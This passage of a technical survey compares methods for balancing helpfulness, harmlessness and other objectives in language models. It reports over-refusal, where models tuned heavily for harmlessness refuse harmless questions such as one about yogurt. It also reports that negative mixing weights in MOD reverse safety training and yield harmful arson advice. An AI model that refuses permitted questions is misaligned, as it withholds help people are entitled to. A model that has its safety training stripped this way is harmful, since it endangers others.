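Zhou and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, using six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. In a controlled test, they used the released BeaverTails reward and cost models both to relabel the data and to judge the results, so the true objectives were known. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of the reinforcement learning baseline. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness, and the baseline did slightly better on harmlessness. The researchers suggest that harmlessness is easy to discover through reinforcement learning because the model can simply refuse. MODPO also beat the weighted mixture of DPO losses.

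With the original human labels, MODPO again had the better front, with GPT-4 judging harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness. It also did better on long-form question answering, where overall preference was paired with relevance, factuality or completeness. In that task, however, the reward models used in training also scored the outputs. Some models with a high weight on factuality or completeness copied passages from the source text.

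| GPU hours per model | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

For six weightings on the safety task, training takes about 24 hours instead of 83. These figures exclude the margin model, which developers train once and reuse for every weighting. MODPO shortens each run, but developers still have to train a separate policy for each weighting.

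The plotted fronts probably make both methods look better than they are. The researchers evaluated each model every tenth of an epoch and left out results that were not on a front, so the plots show the best checkpoints, which are not necessarily the ones a developer would have chosen. No humans evaluated the trained models.

### Rewards-in-Context: target scores in the prompt

A single model can cover many trade-offs if it takes the desired trade-off as input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this with supervised fine-tuning alone. The method scores every response in a dataset with several reward models, rescales each reward model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and writes them into the prompt, rounded to one decimal place. The language model learns to produce each response given its prompt and scores. Bad responses are useful too, because their scores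 teach the model what a low-scoring response looks like.

Few responses in an existing dataset score well on everything, so a second stage adds more:

1. Pick training prompts at random and set every target score to its maximum except one, which takes a random value.
2. Generate responses with these targets and score them with the reward models.
3. Discard any response that falls below the 70th percentile on every score.
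4. Fine-tune on the remaining responses, together with original data filtered in the same way.

A response that scores very well on one objective and very poorly on another passes this filter, which helps fill in the ends of the Pareto front.

Users think in terms of priorities, not target scores, so the method also needs a formula to convert priority weights into targets. Yang and colleagues choose targets that maximize the weighted sum of scores within an assumed front, rather than using the obvious linear formula, in which a weight of 0.3 becomes a target 30% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. The front is a quarter circle when a parameter $p$ is 2. When $p=\infty$, it is a square, which means that every score can reach its maximum at once. The exact solution for a square does not depend on the user's weights, so they modified it. With $N$ objectives, any objective with a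 weight of at least $1/N$ gets its maximum target, and the target for any other falls in proportion to its weight.

If both scores range from −3 to 3, the formulas give these targets:

| Weights | Straight line | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$, modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | −1.2 and 1.2 | −0.6 and 2.5 | 0.6 and 3.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 3.0 and 3.0 |

With the linear formula, giving the objectives equal priority amounts to asking the model for a mediocre response. The other two formulas performed about equally well in tests, and both did better than the linear one. When objectives conflict, though, it may be impossible to meet all the targets in the last column at once, in which case the model has to extrapolate.

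Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with two pairs of objectives for an assistant (helpfulness with either harmlessness or humor) and two for summaries of Reddit posts (faithfulness with either of two preference scores). It produced a better Pareto front than multi-objective RLHF on all four pairs, and the first stage alone gave a reasonable front. The assistant experiment took 54 GPU hours with only the first stage and 153 with two rounds of the second, compared with 1,477 for five runs of multi-objective RLHF.

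The same reward models labeled the data, filtered it and scored the results, so these tests cannot show whether the model learned the objectives or the quirks of the reward models' scores. Yang and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could set harmful targets.

### When a weighted sum misses a trade-off

Both methods use weighted sums, at least to express what the user wants. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that combining objectives this way hides important parts of the Pareto front. Whether it does depends on which policies are available.

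If the policy can be any distribution over responses, every point on the Pareto front is optimal for some weighting of the objectives. Given two policies, one can use the first for 30% of responses and the second for the rest, and the average scores will be 30% of the way from the second policy's to the first's. The achievable averages therefore form a convex set. With two objectives, every point on the front of such a set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side, and the direction of that line gives a pair of weights for which the point is optimal. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which every weighting has exactly one solution and every point on the front has a weighting. KL-penalized reinforcement learning meets these conditions when the policy is unrestricted.

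The picture changes if the policy must give one fixed response. Suppose the careful answer's harmlessness score is 0.5 instead of 1:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 2 |
| Always answer carefully | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always give the harmful answer | 3 | −2 |
| Refuse two thirds of the time, otherwise give the harmful answer | 1 | 0.67 |

Neither of the other two fixed policies beats the careful answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but no weighted sum of the two scores selects it. The careful answer beats refusal only when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6, and at those weights the harmful answer scores higher than both. Maximizing helpfulness subject to a harmlessness score of at least 0.5 would select the careful answer.

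If random choice is allowed, the careful answer is no longer on the Pareto front, because the mixture in the last row is equally helpful and more harmless on average. But that mixture gives a harmful answer a third of the time. Getting the careful answer instead requires a per-response constraint, because no weighting of the average scores will select it.

A trained network falls between these cases. It can represent random choices, but its limited capacity may rule out some policies that would fill a dent, and training may stop short of the best policy for a given weighting. Developers who keep several models can fill the gap between two of them by picking one at random for each request. Adjusting the probability of picking each model can produce any average scores on the line between the two models' scores.

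### MOPO: floors on the secondary objectives

Agnihotri and colleagues also point out that users rarely know what a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness means in practice. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one primary objective and sets floors on the others. It measures each objective by how often the policy's responses would win comparisons against responses from a fixed policy $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\; P_{\text{primary}}(\pi\succ\mu)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_k(\pi\succ\mu)\ge b_k\ \text{ for every other objective } k$$

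A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness means that the policy should win 60% of harmlessness comparisons, which is easier to interpret than a weight.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem with a known front, where both the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. One version uses the rewards

$$r_1=(x+y)^2,\qquad r_2=\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$$

so a larger $y$ raises the first reward and lowers the second. They trained DPO policies on four datasets: comparisons by $r_1$ alone, comparisons by $r_2$ alone, only those pairs on which both rewards agreed, and comparisons by a weighted sum. All four missed large parts of the front. Choosing the response with the highest $r_1$ among those with $r_2$ above a floor came close to the front, as did MOPO.

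The test does not show that floors reach trade-offs that weights cannot. For $x=0.5$, the floor selects an intermediate response. A response of 0.5 has rewards of 1 and 0, and no weighted sum selects it, because the best single response to a fixed prompt is 0 or 1 under any weights. But a policy that chooses 0 and 1 equally often gets higher average rewards on both objectives, 1.25 and 0.06.

For given multipliers, MOPO's solution has the usual closed form, with a weighted sum of win rates as the reward. When optimizing over all distributions, MOPO therefore reaches the same trade-offs as a weighted sum of the same win rates. The difference is that users can specify a floor and MOPO finds the weights for them.

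A policy can also meet a minimum win rate on stored data but miss it in use, because the estimated win rates contain errors. MOPO therefore applies each minimum to a pessimistic estimate, which it computes by giving more weight to the stored responses that contribute least to the win rate. It limits how far the reweighted distribution can move from the reference model. Agnihotri and colleagues report that 7-billion-parameter models trained this way outperformed the baselines.

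### SURF: evenly spaced results

Being able to reach every point in principle is little help if a handful of training runs all give similar results. The five weightings in the table are evenly spaced, but their results are not. On a plot of the two averages, the straight-line distances between neighboring policies are 0.37, 0.90, 1.52 and 1.16. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.25 barely changes the policy, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.75 more than doubles the share of harmful answers.

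Jiang and colleagues derive the speed at which the result moves along the front as the weight changes. For KL-penalized scores and a single prompt, it is

$$v(w)=\frac{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}\big(r-h\big)$$

The result changes fastest at weights where the policy is split between responses on which the two scores disagree. In the example, this variance is 1.3 at a weight of 0, when the policy mostly refuses, and 8.5 at a weight of 0.75.

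The remedy is to choose weights that divide the length of the front equally. In the example, weights of 0, 0.44, 0.62, 0.78 and 1 make all four gaps about 1. For a real model nobody knows the front in advance, so the algorithm, SURF, estimates it during training:

1. Train a model for each current weight, starting with evenly spaced weights.
2. Add up the distances between neighboring results to estimate how far along the front each weight falls.
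3. Choose new weights at equal distances along the estimated front, blending the new estimate with the previous one to limit the effect of noise.
4. Continue training each model with its new weight, and repeat.

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on Reddit summaries with Qwen2.5-0.5B, trading summary quality against faithfulness. Both methods had the same training budget per model:

| | Even weights | SURF |
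|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Relative variation in gaps (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap divided by smallest | 5.9 | 2.9 |

Hypervolume is the area between the front and a fixed poor reference point, so it increases with better scores and broader coverage. The improvement in relative variation is clear. The difference in hypervolume is smaller than the variation between evaluation batches of 64 prompts, and the ratio of gaps is also very noisy.

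Even spacing depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every harmlessness score would stretch the front in that direction and change which weights count as evenly spaced. Like the baseline, SURF needs one model per weight.

### Choosing which weightings to train on

A model that takes the weighting as input raises a similar problem, because developers have to decide which weightings to train it on. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) avoids asking anyone for weights. It draws them at random from normal distributions fitted to the model's own token probabilities, so objectives with higher probabilities tend to get more weight. However, average token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the formula that converts the draws to weights compresses their differences. Without the random noise, averages of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would give weights of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, so the method is probably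 close to random weighting around equal shares. It also gives users nothing to adjust.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, let the user set the weighting of the objectives. Their model, MAESTRO, takes the weighting as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. They found that the best weightings to train on depend on the objectives. Concentrating training on balanced weightings worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness the results collapsed toward a single trade-off. Concentrating on extreme weightings restored the range of trade-offs for that pair.

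MAESTRO adjusts the weights on its objectives during training. It draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that sum to one. In each round, it first samples responses under the current distribution and shifts the distribution toward weightings for which the policy's weighted score is low. It then draws weightings from the new distribution and trains the policy on them with PPO. This maximizes the score under the least favorable distribution of weightings, a max-min objective over trade-offs, not over groups of people. The shift uses each response's approximate rank within its batch instead of its raw score, so an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate.

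The weighted score can be low even when the policy is optimal. Without a KL penalty, the best possible weighted score in the original three-response example is 2 when only harmlessness counts, 3 when only helpfulness counts, and 1 when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.5 and 0.6. With raw scores, the method would keep shifting toward balanced weightings even if the policy were already optimal there. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable score would avoid this but require knowing that score.

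Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with other methods on Llama-2-7B. Panacea is another single model, which builds the weighting into its trainable layers and uses a fixed distribution of weightings. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, the results were:

| | Models trained | Hypervolume | Score at worst-served weighting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | 11 | not reported | not reported | 101.9 |
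| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 6.6 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 1 | 7.7 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 10.6 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO also had a higher hypervolume than two methods that average the weights of separately trained models. In the plotted fronts, it matched or beat multi-objective RLHF with about as much training as one of that method's 11 runs. A MAESTRO model trained on one pair of objectives could also follow instructions about another pair. Changing only the instruction let it cover most of the other pair's front, a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's.

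Changing the weighting of objectives has little effect unless they conflict to some degree. On Reddit summaries, the quality and faithfulness scores ranked responses almost independently, so a policy could raise both with little trade-off. With one choice of quality score, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separate models for each weighting differed only slightly.

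Lee and colleagues then rescored the existing responses with reward models that had not been used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front from Rewards-in-Context collapsed. This supports the suspicion that a model trained to reproduce particular scores learns those scores more than the objectives they are meant to measure.

The new scores also exposed a flaw in every method trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. At high weights on harmlessness, the models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model had rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalized them. Raising the weight on harmlessness may therefore produce more refusals without making the model safer.

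## Averaging the weights of models trained on single objectives

In weight interpolation, developers train one model per objective, then average the models' parameters, also called weights, to produce the trade-offs in between. This takes less compute than training a separate model for every trade-off, and it avoids making a single adjustable model learn many trade-offs at once.

### Rewarded soups

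The best-known version comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. The name follows "model soups", an earlier practice of averaging models trained for the same goal with different settings. Rewarded soups average models trained for different goals:

1. Fine-tune several copies of one starting model, each with reinforcement learning on its own reward.
2. Choose coefficients $\lambda_i$ that sum to one, and compute the averaged parameters $\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ holds the parameters of model $i$.
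3. Run the result as an ordinary model, at the cost of one model.

For example, if a parameter is 0.30 in the helpfulness model and 0.50 in the harmlessness model, a mixture with 75% helpfulness sets it to 0.35. Developers can set the coefficients equal to a user's preference weights, or test several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the best. Neither option requires more training.

### Linear mode connectivity

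It isn't obvious that averaging weights should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ returns the input unchanged both when $a=b=1$ and when $a=b=-1$. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives $a=b=0$, which returns zero for every input.

Averaging is much safer if both networks start from the same point and stay near it. Suppose both start at $a=b=1$, and training moves one to $a=1.2$ and the other to $b=1.2$. Each now multiplies its input by 1.2, and the network with their averaged weights multiplies it by 1.21.

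Linear mode connectivity is the condition that quality does not collapse along the straight line between two models. Rame and colleagues use a strict version, which must hold for every reward $R_k$ and every coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_k\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2\big)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)R_k(\theta_1)+\lambda R_k(\theta_2)$$

The right side is the average score developers would get by keeping both models and picking one at random for each request. The condition means that averaging parameters is at least as good as random choice on every objective. It doesn't guarantee that the averaged model is on the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues state that as a separate hypothesis, and they treat both as hypotheses to test by experiment.

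Earlier research found that models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network usually satisfy the condition, while models trained from scratch do not. If two models' parameters are close enough, the output changes almost linearly between them, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs.

### When the best model is on the line

Near its maximum, a smooth reward is approximately quadratic in the parameters. In the simplest case, the reward falls equally fast in every direction:

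$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\,\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$$

The curvature is then round, and $\eta_i$ sets how steep it is. With preference weight $\mu$ on the second reward and $1-\mu$ on the first, setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best parameters:

$$\theta^*=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1\theta_1+\mu\,\eta_2\theta_2}{(1-\mu)\,\eta_1+\mu\,\eta_2}$$

This is a weighted average of the two models, so the optimum is on the line between them. When $\eta_1=\eta_2$, each model's optimal coefficient equals the preference weight on its reward. When $\eta_2=4\eta_1$ and the preference weights are equal, the optimal coefficient on the second model is 0.8.

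The optimum leaves the line when the curvatures have different shapes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The first reward is highest at $(1,1)$ and the second at $(3,-1)$. With equal preferences, the best $x$ is halfway between the two models, but the best $y$ is 80% of the way to the second, because $r_2$ falls four times as fast as $r_1$ in that direction. Averaging the models with a single coefficient therefore can't give the best $x$ and the best $y$ together.

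| | Parameters | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the models | (2, 0) | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Best point on the line | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best point anywhere | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

Most of the shortfall in this example comes from the choice of coefficient. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.71 recovers 0.64 of the 0.90 shortfall, and recovering the remaining 0.26 requires weights that are not on the interpolation line.

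Rame and colleagues prove a bound on that remaining loss for quadratic rewards whose curvatures align with the same axes. Suppose the user weights two rewards equally, and each reward drops by the same amount when its own best model is replaced by the other reward's best model. The remaining loss is then at most 2.8% of that drop if the two curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 in any direction, at most 17% for a factor of 10, and never more than 25%.

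### Experiments with LLaMA-7B

To test the idea on language models, Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's instructions. They trained it with PPO and low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added parameters that leave the original network unchanged. The tasks were summarizing Reuters news and Reddit posts, answering Stack Exchange questions, writing movie reviews, and acting as a general assistant.

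Each task had two reward models. For summaries, one emphasized completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. On every task, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the two models trained on one reward each, as the strict condition requires. Their front also passed through or near the score of the model trained on the average of both rewards.

For the two summarization tasks, Rame and colleagues also trained separate models for a range of weightings. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better here:

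| | Rewarded soups (two runs) | One run per weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Two runs did slightly worse than the full set on one task and slightly better on the other. The fronts also persisted when training lasted twice as long, and the averaged models' text was about as fluent as the specialists'. In one set of news summaries, the completeness model mentions vigilante mobs in Malawi, suspected vampires, and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. As the faithfulness model's share of the average grows, these details gradually drop out until only "widespread panic and death" is left.

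These tests were fairly easy. Responses were only 16 to 32 tokens long during training. Outside summarization, the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so the objectives hardly conflicted.

### Where averaging fails

Averaging becomes less reliable as the models' weights diverge. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that flipping the signs of two matrices in a transformer's attention layer leaves its output unchanged, much like changing $a=b=1$ to $a=b=-1$ in the tiny network. Averaging the original with the flipped version would set both matrices to zero, and the layer would no longer work. They also prove that, under the usual KL penalty, there are cases in which no average of the specialists is optimal. Averaging therefore has no general guarantee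 of optimality, but the proof does not show that such cases are common when the specialists are fine-tuned from the same starting model.

Training on strongly opposed rewards moves the models' weights further apart. Rame and colleagues saw this with an image generator trained on two aesthetic scores and a detector of unsafe images. The detector tended to rate low-quality images as safer, which conflicted with the two aesthetic scores, and training on all three rewards together worked better than averaging the weights. The researchers suggest training on the combined rewards first and then specializing from that improved starting point.

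Even when a good mixture exists, its coefficients may not match the preference weights. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, tried many mixtures on each prompt and kept the best. Compared with using the preference weights as coefficients, this raised the weighted score by up to 13% on helpfulness and safety, 19% on an assistant task with three objectives, and 25% on summaries.

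These figures overstate the loss from mismatched coefficients, because choosing the best of many responses raises the score whether or not the coefficients are mismatched. When only helpfulness counted, the naive choice was the model trained only on helpfulness, and picking the best mixture for each prompt still raised the score by 6.4%.

Averaged models also inherit errors from the reward models. Averaging can dilute a flaw that only one specialist learned, but not one that they share. A user who puts all the weight on one objective gets that specialist's flaws in full. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a user asks, "Do you know much about drug testing?" With all the weight on safety, the reply is a stock refusal that cites a content policy. The Beaver cost model rated this refusal safer than a factual answer, but an AI judge rated both completely harmless.

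### MOD: combining probabilities

Rame and colleagues found in an image-captioning test that averaging the models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, at twice the running cost. Shi and colleagues develop this approach for language models in multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every specialist assigns a probability to each possible next token, and MOD combines them using the preference weights $w_i$:

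$$\pi_w(\text{token})\ \propto\ \prod_i \pi_i(\text{token})^{\,w_i}$$

The formula comes from the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized objective. Each ideal specialist multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{R_i/\beta}$. Raising each specialist's probabilities to the power $w_i$, where the weights sum to one, and multiplying the results gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\sum_i w_iR_i/\beta}$, up to normalization. This is the optimal policy for the weighted sum of rewards.

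In the three-response example, combining the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists with equal weights produces exactly the optimal policy for the evenly weighted sum, which gives the harmful answer 23% of the time. Picking one of the two specialists at random would give it 43% of the time.

The result is exact only for whole responses. Suppose both specialists begin half their answers with "Sure", but one always continues with instructions and the other with a joke. Every complete response that begins with "Sure" then has zero probability under one of the specialists, so the exact policy never begins with it. MOD gives "Sure" a probability of one half because it uses only the specialists' next-token probabilities.

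When specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor were weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups. MOD also beat rewarded soups on each pair of these objectives, although training directly on the weighted sum did better for harmlessness and humor. On BeaverTails, with DPO-trained specialists, MOD did slightly worse than MODPO, which trains a separate model for each weighting.

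The models need only a common tokenizer, so they can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general answer quality:

| Weights (coding, safety, quality) | Coding | Math | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.7% | 33.0% | 5.0% |
| Safety model alone | 26.2% | 45.5% | 0% |
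| Quality model alone | 27.4% | 49.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0% | 48.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1% | 44.0% | 0.58% |

The last mixture improves on the coding model in every column. But the mixture with nearly equal weights is worse at coding than any of its three specialists, so a mixture's results do not always lie between those of its specialists.

MOD has to run every model for every token. Its performance also depends on how close the specialists are to their ideal policies. Shi and colleagues bound the loss by $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any response and $C$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence of the reference model from each specialist. The bound is $5.4L$ for $C=1$ and about $300L$ for $C=5$. Errors in token log-probabilities add up over a response, so $L$ can be large for long answers.

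The weights can also be negative, which makes it easy to reverse safety training. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the average harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the model trained only on helpfulness. When asked how to set fire to a house, the combined model gave coherent, harmful advice. Parameter averaging with the same weights produced only the word "Start" over and over.

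### Bone Soups: training on mixed rewards

Xie and colleagues also average parameters, but they train each model on a mixture of the rewards instead of a single one, with a share $s$ on its main objective and the rest split equally among the others. In the quadratic example with $s=0.6$, the two models have their optima at $(1.8,-0.45)$ and $(2.2,-0.71)$. Their midpoint is $(2,-0.58)$, where the average reward is −2.60, almost exactly the best possible.

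The coefficients have to account for the mixing. For two objectives, the coefficient of the model that favors the first is

$$\lambda_1=\frac{\mu_1-(1-s)}{2s-1}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the preference weight on the first objective. With $s=0.6$, a preference of 0.6 selects the first model alone, and equal preferences average the two models equally.

For preferences more extreme than the training mixtures, the method must extrapolate beyond the line segment. A user who cares only about $r_1$ gets coefficients of 3 and −2, which lead to $(1,0.06)$ and a reward of −0.87, whereas a model trained on $r_1$ alone would score 0. Bone Soups improves balanced trade-offs but can do worse at extreme preferences, and a larger $s$ shifts the balance back toward the extremes.

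In the experiments, Xie and colleagues chose $s$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after short trial runs. They measured hypervolume, for which higher is better, with Llama-2-7B on three pairs of objectives. The comparison included Rewards-in-Context, which puts target scores in the prompt:

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
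| MOD | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

Bone Soups clearly beats the methods that use single-objective specialists. Part of its lead may come from an extra step in which Xie and colleagues push the averaged model farther from its starting point, by an amount tuned on validation data. This step can raise reward scores regardless of which models are averaged, but it also increases the risk of overoptimization. The evaluation used only reward models and GPT-4, with no human judges.

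MOD and rewarded soups perform almost equally well in this table, unlike in Shi and colleagues' experiments. One would expect similar results when the specialists' parameters stay close together, because averaging them then approximates averaging the models' outputs.

### Evolutionary Soups: coefficients that vary by prompt and layer

All these methods apply the same coefficients to every prompt. Kong and colleagues argue that the safety specialist should get little weight on a harmless question and more on a dangerous one. Their method adds a small gating network that computes the specialists' coefficients at each layer from the model's internal state there, so the mixture depends on the prompt, the layer and the text so far.

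An evolutionary search finds the gating networks while the specialists stay fixed:

1. Start with 20 random gating networks for two objectives, or 40 for three.
2. Combine pairs of them and add random changes to produce new ones.
3. Score the old and new networks on 1,024 fresh prompts.
4. Discard any that another beats on all objectives, then keep those that add most to the hypervolume, and repeat.

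The search produces a set of gating networks with different trade-offs. For a given preference, the developer selects the one that scores best.

Kong and colleagues compare six methods on three tasks, with every score scaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Beaver" balances helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails, "Summary" has three measures of summary quality, and "Assistant" covers harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. They report the usual weighted score and the largest weighted shortfall from a perfect score of 1 on any objective. With equal preferences, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as two scores of 0.6, but a shortfall of 0.35 instead of 0.2. These are the averages over all the preferences tested:

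| Method | Beaver, score | Summary, score | Assistant, score | Beaver, shortfall | Summary, shortfall | Assistant, shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.169 |
| MOD | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.169 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.189 | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.491 | 0.585 | 0.671 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 0.215 |
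| One run per weighting | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 | 0.236 | 0.268 | 0.165 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 0.135 | 0.159 | 0.149 |

HoE trains its gating with reinforcement learning. The comparison omits Bone Soups, although it is the closest competitor that also averages parameters.

Evolutionary Soups leads on every measure except the Assistant score, where training a separate model for each weighting does better. The comparison somewhat favors Evolutionary Soups, because Kong and colleagues select its best-matching gating network for each preference, while rewarded soups and MOD must use coefficients equal to the preference weights. Rame and colleagues' recipe for rewarded soups also allows developers to test several mixtures and keep the best.

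The baseline that trains one model per weighting also looks unreliable. On Beaver, with all the weight on safety, it scored 0.65, while the safety specialist used in the soups scored 0.96 after training for the same objective. The lower score comes from a single run, which probably went wrong.

Parameter averaging achieved little on the Beaver task. The two measures together imply that a soup weighted 90% toward the safety specialist scored about 0.96 for safety and 0.06 for helpfulness, while one weighted 90% toward the helpfulness specialist scored about 0.05 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Under equal preferences, choosing between these two at random would give a weighted score of 0.51, and the evenly averaged model got 0.52. Evolutionary Soups reached 0.61, but the methods were almost tied when preferences strongly favored one objective.

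An ablation on Beaver supports varying the coefficients by layer for only one of two base models. Using a single set of coefficients for all layers lowered the weighted score from 0.776 to 0.750 with LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 0.806 to 0.804 with Qwen2-7B.

Across the three tasks, training the specialists took 152 GPU hours and the search took another 350, so Evolutionary Soups used more than three times as much GPU time as rewarded soups. Training a separate model for each weighting took 944 hours. Like MOD, Evolutionary Soups has to run all the specialists' adapters during generation, which takes more compute than running a single averaged model.

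Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind use a rule to construct intermediate trade-offs and never train on them. Evolutionary Soups partly addresses this objection because its search scores the mixed models directly, but it leaves the specialist models unchanged. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed specialists limit which trade-offs their method can reach.

### Weight averaging in released models

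Developers of widely used models average parameters mostly to combine several runs with the same goal, as in model soups. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta describes averaging models from experiments with different data or training settings at the reward modeling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO stages, but does not report the benefit separately. Google averaged models from runs with different settings for Gemma 2, also in 2024, and says this improved overall performance.

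In 2025, Google trained Gemma 3 using a version of WARP, a later method from Rame and others that averages policies trained by reinforcement learning. Google also averaged reward models trained on human feedback, which is meant to make them harder to exploit. This addresses errors in the reward models before any policy can inherit them.

Cohere's Command A, also from 2025, is closer to rewarded soups. Cohere trained separate experts in areas such as code, safety and multilingual text, then merged their parameters with a weighted average. It reported that the merged model kept most of the experts' abilities and that teams could work on their own areas in parallel. After the merge, Cohere did further preference training. In all these releases the developer fixed the coefficients in advance, so users received one model and could not adjust the trade-off.

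## Max-min objectives across groups and reward models

Most of the methods so far require someone to choose a weight, a budget or a target. A max-min objective avoids that choice by maximizing the score of whichever group or reward model currently scores lowest. Researchers have mostly used it when the scores represent the preferences of different groups of people, who may want opposite things from the same model.

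### One reward model for people who disagree

Suppose 80% of annotators want answer A and 20% want answer B. Each group gives its own answer a reward of 1 and the other answer 0. The average reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so a policy that maximizes it without a KL penalty always gives A. The majority then gets a reward of 1 and the minority gets 0. A max-min objective instead leads to an even split between the answers, which gives each group an average reward of 0.5.

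A KL penalty softens the first result, but sometimes only slightly. If annotators always pick their group's answer, the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 1.39 between the two scores. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives A 80% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 94% with $\beta=0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives B about once in a million responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that weak regularization can magnify small aggregation errors in this way. They add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which discards the minority's judgments.

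However, a single reward model doesn't always follow the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, C, D and the other 40% rank them C, D, A. A beats a random alternative 60% of the time and C does so 70% of the time, so C gets the highest reward even though most people prefer A. With only two answers, the one most people prefer gets the higher reward.

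The majority view in preference data depends on which contractors the developer hired. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not capture society's preferences.

### The impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to prove that a single reward cannot serve diverse groups. They define a group's alignment gap as the KL-penalized reward it would get from its own best policy, minus what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward. For a group $u$ that makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the annotators, their theorem is

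$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; C\,(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon\,/\,\beta^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. The constant $C$ depends on the features used to compute rewards and on the lowest probability that the policies give any response. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. The proof assumes unlimited data, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and exactly one minority group, whose preferences are farther from some other group's than anyone else's are.

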